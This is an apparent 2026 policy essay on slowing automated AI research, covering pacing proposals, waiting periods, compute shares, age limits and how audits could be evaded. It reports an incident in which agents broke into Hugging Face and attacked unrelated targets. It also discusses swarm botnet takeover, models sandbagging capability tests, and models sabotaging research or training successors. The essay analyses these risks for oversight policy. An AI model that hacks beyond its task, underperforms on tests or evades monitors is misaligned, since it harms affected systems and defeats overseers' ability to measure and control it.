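IFP supports a three-year cybersecurity program called Operation Patchlight, which would give the people who defend critical infrastructure free computing power and AI tools to find and repair flaws in open-source code. A second project would use AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of old code into Rust, a programming language that prevents many common security errors. The second project's goal is to secure the most important software libraries before 2030. In August, however, IFP estimated that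 Chinese organizations would be able to widely deploy models as capable as Mythos by the end of 2026. Neither project could finish by then, though Patchlight could repair some of the worst flaws.

Defending against engineered diseases is harder because attackers mostly lack knowledge, which AI can supply, while defenders need factories and equipment. How much AI helps a novice make a biological weapon is disputed, and IFP notes that the measured effect was not significant as of mid-2025. IFP wants companies that make custom DNA to screen their customers and orders. It also proposes spending $80 million a year to look for new pathogens in samples from travelers, patients and wastewater, and stockpiling respirators. Most of these measures would also help in a natural pandemic, so they are perhaps the best example of preparations a government would not regret.

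Other recommendations are less clearly low-regret. IFP wants to extend the American lead through tighter controls on sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and through more electricity and data centers in the US. Chip companies would lose sales, and the controls could damage the trust that Reif's dialogue depends on. IFP answers that a longer lead would give the US more time to manage risks and more leverage in negotiations. That is true only if a future administration chooses to use the lead to proceed cautiously, and it might prefer to use it to gain further advantage over China.

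### The economists' statement

On July 13, 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a short statement called *We Must Act Now*. Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organized it (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). The signatories wrote that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They listed large-scale job losses among the risks and big gains in living standards among the opportunities. They asked economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study transformative AI and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer it toward complementing people.

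Within days, nearly 2,000 people had signed the statement. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) lists Paul Krugman on the left and Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right, as well as Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. Axios attributed the broad agreement to the statement being "tight and vague". The statement names no law, tax, agency or budget, so Congress could pass almost any AI bill, or only fund more research, and claim to have followed the economists' advice.

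The signatories don't all want the same thing. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, long skeptical of claims that AI will greatly raise productivity, signed because he wants companies to stop pursuing AGI, which he sees as a plan to displace people from meaningful work. Stopping that pursuit would be a far bigger intervention than improving statistics. John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution mocked the idea that policymakers should act "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine, and he thinks those who steered nuclear power destroyed it.

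Cochrane's objection is strong against choosing a direction for AI now but weak against studying AI's effects on the economy. Cunningham, who works at the AI research organization METR, compared the present situation to driving in fog. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *We are driving in the fog* that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, found five competing measures of how exposed a job is to AI. Some record what workers use AI for, while others estimate what it could do in theory. The measures differ most on the jobs people worry about most, such as telemarketing, tax preparation and writing. If Congress reserved help for workers in "exposed" occupations, the choice of measure could determine who received it.

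Korinek, who was on leave at Anthropic when he signed, argued that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late." MacAskill and Moorhouse make the same point about slow work, and it is more convincing for some economic policies than for others.

### Preparing for job losses

Proposals for helping workers multiplied in 2026. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) calls the result "a soup, not a plan." Many of the bills in Congress would fund training, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*.

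Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) is more systematic. It proposes some policies for unemployment of about 5 percent, stronger ones for about 10 percent, and others for unprecedented levels. Anthropic has an interest in policies that compensate workers without restricting its products. But the company reports evidence against its own suggestions and accepts that governments may have to manage how fast firms replace workers if unemployment reaches recession levels.

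Wage insurance is one of the measures it recommends for today's economy. When someone loses a job and takes a lower-paid one, the government temporarily pays them part of the difference. For example, if a program covered half the loss, a worker who went from $80,000 a year to $60,000 would receive $10,000 a year. This encourages people to accept a new job sooner. American evidence suggests that wage insurance raises employment and pays for itself through higher income tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits, but studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. It also can't help people who find no new job, and there would be many of them if AI became a general substitute for human labor.

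Anthropic also proposes giving Americans investment accounts that could hold shares in AI companies. The accounts have to start early because, at an annual return of 7 percent, $1,000 grows to about $3,400 in 18 years but only about $1,150 in two. As Anthropic concedes, they would do little for someone who lost a job in 2028, so the people most worried about a takeoff have the least reason to rely on them.

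Unemployment insurance works faster, but only if the computer systems that run it are up to date. During the pandemic, many states took months to introduce emergency benefits because their systems were so old. Replacing those systems is too slow to do in the middle of a crisis, and it would be useful in any recession. Anthropic also wants benefits to last longer automatically when unemployment rises. A bill that Senator Ron Wyden introduced in October would do something similar. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reports that it would pay benefits for 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 percent, compared with the current standard of up to 26. With an automatic rule like this, the government wouldn't have to settle which jobs are exposed to AI or wait for Congress to vote.

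Representative Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) proposes a larger response in case mass unemployment comes anyway. According to Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026), the bill would tax tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, and spend the money on jobs in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Anthropic's plan for mass unemployment includes new taxes and payments resembling a universal basic income, according to Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*.

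AI has not caused mass unemployment so far. Acemoglu told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI’s Economic Reckoning*, that AI would probably displace 10 percent of jobs within a decade. That is a serious loss, but a working unemployment system could probably handle it if it came gradually.

### If change comes in months

Preparation takes time, which a fast takeoff might not allow. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century running ten times as fast, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the actual crisis, thought a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. IFP itself considers a future in which AI makes leaps as large as Mythos every week, or even every day. At that pace, software that engineers plan to rewrite by 2030 would not be ready in time to help.

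Some people therefore want restraints on AI as well. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote an essay on the race to superintelligence, told Axios that development should take many years, perhaps a decade, instead of a single year (*New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used to support measures that mainly gathered information and kept options open. In June he argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency is no longer enough. He now wants mandatory testing of the most powerful models and a government power to block the release of dangerous ones.

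In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at IFP reply that slowing development takes preparation too. They say IFP's own plan to restrict research past a threshold would be impossible without work that starts now, including defining the threshold, measuring whether a company has crossed it and finding a way to check on rivals. Better defenses would also let society cope with more capable AI before it had to slow development. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a sign that a takeoff has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers, because a series of modest advances may never look like an emergency.

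They also suggest that faster progress now could make a takeoff gentler. If people find many of the possible improvements to AI software early, fewer will remain for AI to find all at once. If so, slowing development today could make the eventual jump worse. But faster progress would also bring the takeoff closer, leaving less time to prepare.

The reply answers anyone who would pass a speed limit without giving the government a way to tell who was breaking it, but it doesn't explain why a government should prepare everything except the legal power to slow research. IFP wants CAISI to write guidelines for a sudden rise in capabilities, but it doesn't ask the government or the companies to commit to following them. If AI then crossed the threshold and existing law proved inadequate, Congress would have to write a new law during the emergency, which is the kind of improvisation IFP wants to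 avoid. IFP reasonably fears that officials would misuse a standing power. A law that took effect only at a defined threshold, and expired unless Congress renewed it, would reduce that danger, and the argument for preparing early applies to such a law too.

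## The view that AI research done by AI should be slowed by law

Some people want governments to have the legal power that IFP leaves out. They would let companies keep developing AI, but slowly enough for testing, security and monitoring to keep up. In 2026 this view gained prominent supporters inside the industry. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that company founders and chief scientists were taking up the campaign for a slowdown, which skeptics, academics and opponents of local data centers had once led.

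### The employees' letter

On July 28 employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (reprinted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). The signatories wrote that the leading companies think they may soon automate AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They added that society may need more time, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Their one request was for the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

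SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports 1,134 signatories on the first day. A copy of that day's list, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), shows that 267 of them withheld their names. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories by August 2, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter had support from company leaders as well as staff. Amodei signed it, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it as companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped with the wording.

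Signatories didn't have to believe that anyone should slow down in 2026. The Decoder noted that the text calls for neither a stop nor a pause, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described it as a request for tools to use if a slowdown ever became necessary. Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compared pausing to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to refusing to attach a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour, at least until the driver can turn it off. Another person Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* had "no idea" how to measure the speed limit, which has turned out to be one of the harder problems.

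Anthropic had already suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI in June, modeled loosely on arms-control agreements for nuclear missiles. Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine, because Amodei's essays suggested to him that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. On September 4, in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws asked the companies to slow down together, which they thought was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

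### Amodei's case for slowing down

Eight days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he gave two reasons why he had changed his mind about how much caution was enough. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) gives some outside evidence for this. It reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. A near doubling in the speed of progress is a large effect, but well short of a runaway process.

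Amodei's other reason was the July incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but he worries about an equally misaligned and more capable swarm. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The incident is good evidence that agents can misbehave in this way, but much weaker evidence about when they could do it on that scale.

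The two reasons support somewhat different policies. If the danger is that AI speeds up its own development, the obvious remedy is to limit the use of AI in research. But a company could build a more dangerous swarm using only human researchers and more chips, so limiting automated research would only partly address the second danger.

Amodei proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He stressed that he was not proposing to halt the training of new models.

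He also explained why he hadn't supported the calls for a slowdown in 2023. He thinks nobody could have used the time well, because the models of that year were too weak to deceive people or attack computers. Studying them to learn about the dangers of later AI would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn what can go wrong from today's models, and he thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good argument for slowing down now, but it doesn't favor pacing over a pause, because researchers could also study today's models during a pause.

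### Five principles for a federal law

On November 30, Amodei published an outline for federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Parekh notes in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026) that the legislation would cover only companies at or near the frontier.

Under the outline's first principle, companies would have to assess the dangers of a new frontier model each time they began training it or using it internally. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, adds that they would disclose serious incidents and share sensitive details with independent evaluators or regulators. This principle would give the government information but no power to stop anything. The timing of the assessments matters most, because they would also cover models that a company uses only privately.

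Testing and auditing would give the government its strongest power. Government agencies, or private organizations they license, would test frontier models for dangers in biology and cybersecurity, loss of control and other threats to national security. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to the public, the government could block its release. It could also block its training or its use inside the company, which goes further than the power over releases that Amodei asked for in June.

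Amodei wants officials to follow a well-defined administrative process so that they can't make arbitrary decisions in secret. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, supports the power but doubts that any process could avoid contested judgments while the science of risk assessment is so immature (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). He seems right, because even if a court can check that an agency followed its procedure, the procedure can't settle how large a chance of losing control is acceptable.

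Under the principle on embedded evaluators, outsiders would work inside each frontier company with roughly the same access as an employee. They would judge whether the company's safety practices were adequate and check that the practices worked as described. Bank regulators sometimes station supervisors inside banks in a similar way. The government would require companies to admit the evaluators. Other parts of the outline depend on them because, without someone inside, it would be hard to tell whether a company was secretly using a new model for forbidden research. In September, Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators, and in October it agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. A law would still have to specify who appoints the evaluators, because an evaluator whom the company chooses and can dismiss is less independent than a bank supervisor.

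The fourth principle is the speed limit. Companies have for years used AI for jobs such as writing code that filters data, which Amodei considers unremarkable. He wants to prevent "full RSI", his name for the last stage of recursive self-improvement, which he thinks would be dangerous for any company to attempt. To separate the two, the law would impose a waiting period on any frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities", during which no company could use the model to make future frontier models more capable. The wait would start at 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially.

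The last principle, pacing, is about how fast capabilities advance across the industry, whatever the cause. According to Parekh's summary, the law would define capability thresholds, and the government could block the training or deployment of a model that crossed one without matching gains in safety and security. Lifland would rather cap the compute companies use for AI research, partly because he doesn't think regulators can yet judge whether a company's safety measures are good enough.

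### What a waiting period would do

A company could continue its research during the wait with its previous model. Suppose the new model would make research *s* times as fast as the old one does. In a wait of *W* days, the company does work that would have taken *W*/*s* days with the new model, so it loses *W* × (1 − 1/*s*) days. If *s* is 1.5, the company loses 20 days in a 60-day wait and fewer than five in a 14-day wait. If the new model is hardly better than the old one, the company loses almost no time. The rule would therefore have its largest effect during a takeoff, when each model is much better than the last.

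A wait would also limit how often the loop could repeat, because no model could help build its successor until *W* days after its own training had finished. If each model helped build the next, a wait of 60 days would allow about six new models a year, compared with about 26 for a wait of 14 days. Amodei compares the rule to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which keep a chain reaction from running out of control.

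Lifland used the AI Futures Project's takeoff model to estimate how much this would delay AI that could automate all AI research, and AI that could automate nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
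|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

These numbers are very uncertain. Lifland's are the medians of wide distributions, and he generously assumes that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in an AI model. The estimates roughly agree, but they don't independently confirm each other because they all come from one forecasting model.

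Gould and Bostock still make a serious point against the proposal. Amodei hoped that pacing would add a year or two, but a 60-day wait would add about four months. To reach that goal, either the agency would have to lengthen the wait a great deal, or the thresholds in the last principle would have to produce most of the delay. The agency's discretion to lengthen the wait may therefore matter more than the number of days in the law.

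A company might avoid the required wait by making many small improvements, none of which counted as "significantly greater capabilities". *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes a rule that would close this loophole. Regulators would compare each version of a model with the last one that had completed its wait, so that small gains added up. The wait would start when the company filed a digital fingerprint of the model with an auditor, which would make it harder to substitute a better version later.

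### What Anthropic does voluntarily

Anthropic is trying a shorter wait of its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable, but may use it for safety and security work. Amodei calls this an experiment and says the period may get longer.

Fourteen days is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to impose. The Straits Times sees the difference as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to keep releasing models. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14 days, Häggström wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that he should have said 85 instead of 50.

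Amodei could reply that he wants a law because a company that waited 90 days alone would fall behind rivals that didn't wait. That is a fair defense of the gap between 14 days and 60, but it is also a reason to expect little from voluntary waiting periods at any company.

Anthropic has also postponed its next training run. Amodei writes that pretraining, the first stage, will begin in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wants the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy the model. He says that no safety or security incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Anthropic has separately paused general releases of new frontier models until its systems for detecting misuse improve, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s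 next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Some coverage described the training delay itself as a pause on releasing the next model.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's modeling suggests that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, although he thinks this estimate is a little low. Both may be right, because a company can give up much of its lead without delaying dangerous AI by much.

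Anthropic's transfers of staff to safety work may matter more than its delays. It reassigned dozens of technical staff from the teams that build its models to alignment, security and monitoring, and it is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. According to Parekh, the company also repaired over 18,000 of its own security flaws, many of them found by its models. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the flaws were. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that investors always punish restraint.

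### Where the other companies agree

Altman, Elon Musk, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella agreed with Amodei's September call within hours, according to Parekh. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, disagreed, and the Trump administration rejected the idea.

This agreement was broad but not very demanding. The three steps in the September essay contain no waiting period or threshold, so the executives could endorse them without accepting any particular limit or giving up the use of AI in their research. The day before Amodei published his November outline, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. Pacing allows some automated research, so the two are consistent, but how much it would restrict such research depends on the details.

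OpenAI and Anthropic differ on those details. In November Pachocki proposed that each company adopt common limits on capability and promise not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a given milestone. Companies could start without waiting for Congress, but any of them could also quit. Amodei thinks one company's defection would be enough to endanger the public, so he wants a law that binds everyone to the same rules. The problem resembles a prisoner's dilemma. Every company might prefer that all of them slow down rather than none, yet each would gain by racing ahead whatever the others chose.

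Pachocki's limits would rest partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. If a model assigns probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ to the words that actually come next, its loss is the average of −ln *p*ᵢ. A model that always gives the correct word a one-in-ten chance has a loss of about 2.3, and a better model has a lower loss. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4 by publishing his company's loss over time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore respect a limit on loss and still make its models much better at AI research.

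### Whether a competitor should design the limits

Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, objects that a leading competitor should not design the limits. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, likewise called the November plan "regulatory capture".

Small choices of wording could favor Anthropic. The waiting period would apply to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", and its effect depends on which model is used for comparison. If it is the company's own previous model, everyone at the frontier waits and the leader probably keeps its lead. If it is the best model in the industry, only the leader waits and its rivals can catch up. Anthropic would gain from the first version whenever it was ahead, and a legislator who copied Anthropic's text might not notice that there was a choice.

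A company seeking protection would be unlikely to propose other parts of the outline. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that federal law should mainly set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. Complying with the federal law would not shield a company from lawsuits over harm it carelessly caused. Under the outline, the government could also stop Anthropic from training its own models.

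Amodei says that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. That answers people who think he wants to avoid regulation, but it doesn't answer Karpf, because a company can sincerely want regulation and still prefer the kind that suits it. Congress could better answer Karpf by treating the outline as evidence from an interested party and letting independent experts set the numbers. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that it was important to have "AI expertise that is not owned by AI companies".

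The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, published a joint statement on November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and that the organizers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. On November 19, more than 100 protesters outside the company's headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, and a former employee who had resigned over safety spoke to them.

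Amodei defends Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top". He argues that a careful company at the frontier can show that good practices are possible and make its rivals adopt them, partly because they compete for the same staff. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and he says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He concedes that being ahead also accelerates the whole field and that Anthropic has made mistakes, but he thinks its record supports the strategy because it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

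Mowshowitz replies that the strategy encourages rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better practices, which is not worth it if even the best practices are inadequate. He adds that a company in second place can still set an example. Amodei agrees, but thinks the example has less force. This is hard to settle from outside because nobody can observe how fast the field would have moved without Anthropic. Whether the company is hypocritical matters less to the case for a law, because a legislator who thinks Anthropic is reckless has more reason to want binding limits on it.

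### Why Amodei rejects a pause

Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes that people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

The worry about authoritarian states also applies to pacing, though less strongly. Amodei would combine domestic limits with tighter controls on chip sales to China and better protection against theft, to preserve the American lead while companies slow down. According to Parekh, Amodei thinks that lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, which is shorter than the year or two he hopes to gain. He would therefore need the controls to lengthen the lead, or China to slow down too.

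He feels the harm of delay personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. This harm is a reason to keep any delay short, but it doesn't show that a brief pause would be worse than several years of slower progress, which would also postpone cures.

Most of the disagreement is about whether people can learn to build advanced AI safely in the time that pacing would provide. Amodei thinks that with the right choices the risks can become very small, though Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Lifland thinks the work will take many years, even with AI's help, and the AI Futures Project therefore favors pausing first and negotiating with China afterward. A modest slowdown could make a large difference if Amodei is right, but if Lifland is right, companies would reach superintelligence a few months later and still not know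 how to control it. Amodei's promise to stop would protect against that only if Anthropic recognized its mistake in time, and the promise is harder to rely on because in February Anthropic dropped its earlier commitments to pause.

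## Ways to limit the speed of AI research, and how each could be enforced

Calling for slower AI progress is easier than saying what companies would have to do differently. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, and he expects policymakers to adopt a flawed version unless someone develops a better one first.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published on August 5, 2026, a week after the employees' letter, contains four designs. The group worked on them for less than a week and calls them tentative. It would start with the simplest design and move toward rules that are harder to run but better if officials run them well. It would use the compute shares or the age limit, but not both.

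| Design | Rule | What inspectors measure | What slows most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopgap pause | All compute serves outside customers | Use of compute | All frontier training |
| Compute shares | At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Use of compute, with capability tests as a check | Experiments and training, mostly early in a takeoff |
| Age limit | Only models at least about nine months old may do AI research | Which models do research, and when their training ended | Automated research, mostly late in a takeoff |
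| Risk ceiling | Each company's assessed risk stays below a limit, such as 1% a month | Assessors' estimates of probability | Whatever the assessors consider most dangerous |

Under all four, outside auditors would do most of the inspecting, with much the same access that Amodei wants for embedded evaluators. The auditors could come from private organizations or a government agency.

### A stopgap pause

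The simplest rule would let a company use its compute only to answer requests from outside customers. Any chips that customers didn't need would sit idle. The company could keep earning money from its existing models, but it couldn't train new ones or run experiments. Auditors could check compliance fairly easily, because any training would break the rule.

A company could partly get around the pause. Before the pause began, it could have its models generate a large stock of training data to use afterward. During the pause, its staff could still work out how to run models with less compute, so the same chips would do more once research resumed.

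How much time a pause gains therefore depends on what happens when it ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* compares two simple models. In one, progress resumes at its old rate, so a six-month pause delays every later advance by six months. In the other, companies catch up to where they would have been, and the pause gains almost nothing in the long run. The real effect is probably somewhere in between. Catching up could also be dangerous, because several months of progress might arrive at once.

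A complete pause would also stop safety research that needs a company's own chips. The AI Futures Project would like to exempt this research but thinks regulators would struggle to tell it apart from capability research. Outside researchers could still study existing models as customers, but they couldn't run training experiments. Losing safety research is a serious drawback for a policy meant to give that research more time, and a good reason to replace the pause quickly.

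### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

Compute shares, which limit how a company divides its compute, would let some research resume. Each frontier company would spend at least 70 percent of its compute on outside customers and at least 25 percent on safety research that it publishes. It could instead donate the safety share to nonprofit organizations. This would leave at most 5 percent for capability research, which includes training new models, running experiments and running the AI that helps with either.

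Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and gives 70 to customers, 25 to published safety research, and 5 to capability research. Some safety research also improves capabilities. For example, a technique that makes a model report its own mistakes also makes it a better programmer. The AI Futures Project assumes that the 25 units of safety research advance capabilities as much as 5 more units of capability research would. It therefore models the company as if it gave 90 units to customers and 10 to capability research.

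More generally, if a unit of safety research advances capabilities *k* times as much as a unit of capability research, the effective figure is 5 + 25*k*. The group's assumption amounts to a *k* of 0.2. If *k* were 0.5, the effective figure would be 17.5, so the rule's strength depends heavily on *k*, which the group assumed rather than measured.

Even 17.5 units would be a steep cut. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give the example of a company that, without any limit, uses 66 percent of its compute to improve capabilities and only about a fifth to serve customers. To comply with the 70 percent minimum, that company would have to use more than three times as much compute to serve customers, and it would probably have to cut its prices to find enough demand. The rule would therefore slow the arrival of better AI but spread existing AI through the economy faster,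 which people who worry mainly about jobs might not welcome.

A percentage limit also becomes less restrictive as the company buys chips. If the company's total compute doubled every year, 10 percent of it would exceed the original 66 units in less than three years. The government would have to keep lowering the percentage or switch to an absolute limit.

The publication requirement is needed because regulators would struggle to decide what counts as safety research. Most research is probably a mixture of safety and capability work, and the company knows much more about it than the regulator does. But a company that has to publish its results has little reason to pass off capability research as safety research, because it would pay the full cost while its competitors shared the benefit.

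Too much openness would make the safety research less useful, because a company won't test its best models and methods if doing so means giving them away. The AI Futures Project would therefore begin with a safety share of about 5 percent, so that companies could do little harm even if they misused all of it. Companies would publish all results, and all code apart from agreed exceptions, such as code that reveals a model's design. Researchers could ask the auditors to let them withhold more. The auditors would see the full records and make sure that any advance in capabilities became public. Once this worked, the government could raise the share to 25 percent.

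Publication removes a company's reason to cheat, but it doesn't stop safety research from improving capabilities. It also spreads the improvements to every competitor, including foreign companies that the rule doesn't cover.

Another weakness of a fixed share is that it adds most of its time early in a takeoff. Suppose that at full speed the early stage would take 12 months and the late stage two, and that the rule halves the speed of both. The rule would add 12 months to the early stage but only two to the late one. The AI Futures Project would prefer most of the added time to come late, because that stage is more dangerous and researchers would by then have more capable AI to help them with safety. The government could address this by tightening the shares as capabilities rose.

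In a blog version of the November proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15 percent cap on capability research, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use that time to set up something more durable.

### Checking how a company uses its chips

Enforcing any limit on compute requires knowing what the chips are doing. Dean and Larsen propose that each company log every job, including who started it, which chips it used and for how long, and what code and data it ran. The log would also show whether the output of a customer's request was later used in training. The company would convert the compute from its different chips into a common unit, and AI and human reviewers would sort the jobs into categories. About every two weeks, the company would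 publish the totals, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as something other than capability research. An outside auditor would check the results.

In this scheme, work that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capability research. That is stricter than the August design, which lets a company count mixed work toward its safety share if it publishes the work.

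Two of the loopholes that most worry Dean and Larsen are that a company could use computers missing from its records and that it could label capability research as something else. Both can happen without an outright lie, for example when a team describes a mixed project in the most favorable way. They want companies eventually to include the figures in their financial disclosures or in reports required by law, so that executives face real penalties for false ones. They expect this would also make chief executives check their staff more carefully.

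Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version of their scheme could withstand determined cheating. With further measures, they believe auditors could hold the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of a company's total compute, the error is larger than the 5 percent allowance in the August design, and a company that reported using 5 percent of its compute for capability research might actually be using 11 percent. The same error would matter less under a 15 percent cap, since the true figure would be at most 21 percent.

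A company could also outsource the work to another firm, which would use the company's model as an ordinary customer to generate training data and then sell the data back. The compute would count as serving customers. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' activity. It thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough to catch violations if the penalties were harsh, but it would prefer to have auditors inside the company as well.

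Physical measurements could help catch a company that falsified its logs. IFP describes power meters that could distinguish training from inference, because training typically draws more power, in large, coordinated peaks. It is unclear whether the meters would still work if a company disguised its training as inference. Inspectors could also rerun a small random sample of jobs to check the results against the records, which would help deter cheating on the rest. These methods are immature. They also reveal what kind of job a chip ran but not its purpose, so a power meter couldn't separate a safety experiment from a capability experiment. IFP thinks that within one country, the threat of legal action may be enough without any new technology.

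The AI Futures Project also wants the government to test how fast capabilities are improving and to adjust the shares if the pace is too fast. It suggests a single measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, with some private tests that companies can't prepare for. A company might deliberately train its models to do badly on the tests. To detect this, testers could give a model extra training on AI research tasks and see whether its performance suddenly jumped, and AI auditors could search the company's research for signs that it had taught the model to underperform.

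### Allowing only older models to do research

Under the age limit, a company could use an AI model for research only after a set time, perhaps nine months, had passed since the model finished training. The limit would not restrict compute. It is the same kind of rule as the waiting period that Amodei proposed in November, but several times longer.

The longer wait matters because a slightly older model is nearly as good as a new one. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months, a nine-month-old model can handle tasks about 41 percent as long as the newest model can, and a 60-day-old model can handle tasks about 82 percent as long. If it doubles every four months, the figures are about 21 and 71 percent. Gould and Bostock say the small gap after 60 days is why a wait of that length would delay superintelligence so little.

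Like a shorter wait, the age limit has the most effect late in a takeoff, when models are improving fastest. Fixed compute shares have the least effect at that stage. The age limit should also appeal to people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself, since it will burden companies little if those people are right. And it would delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals.

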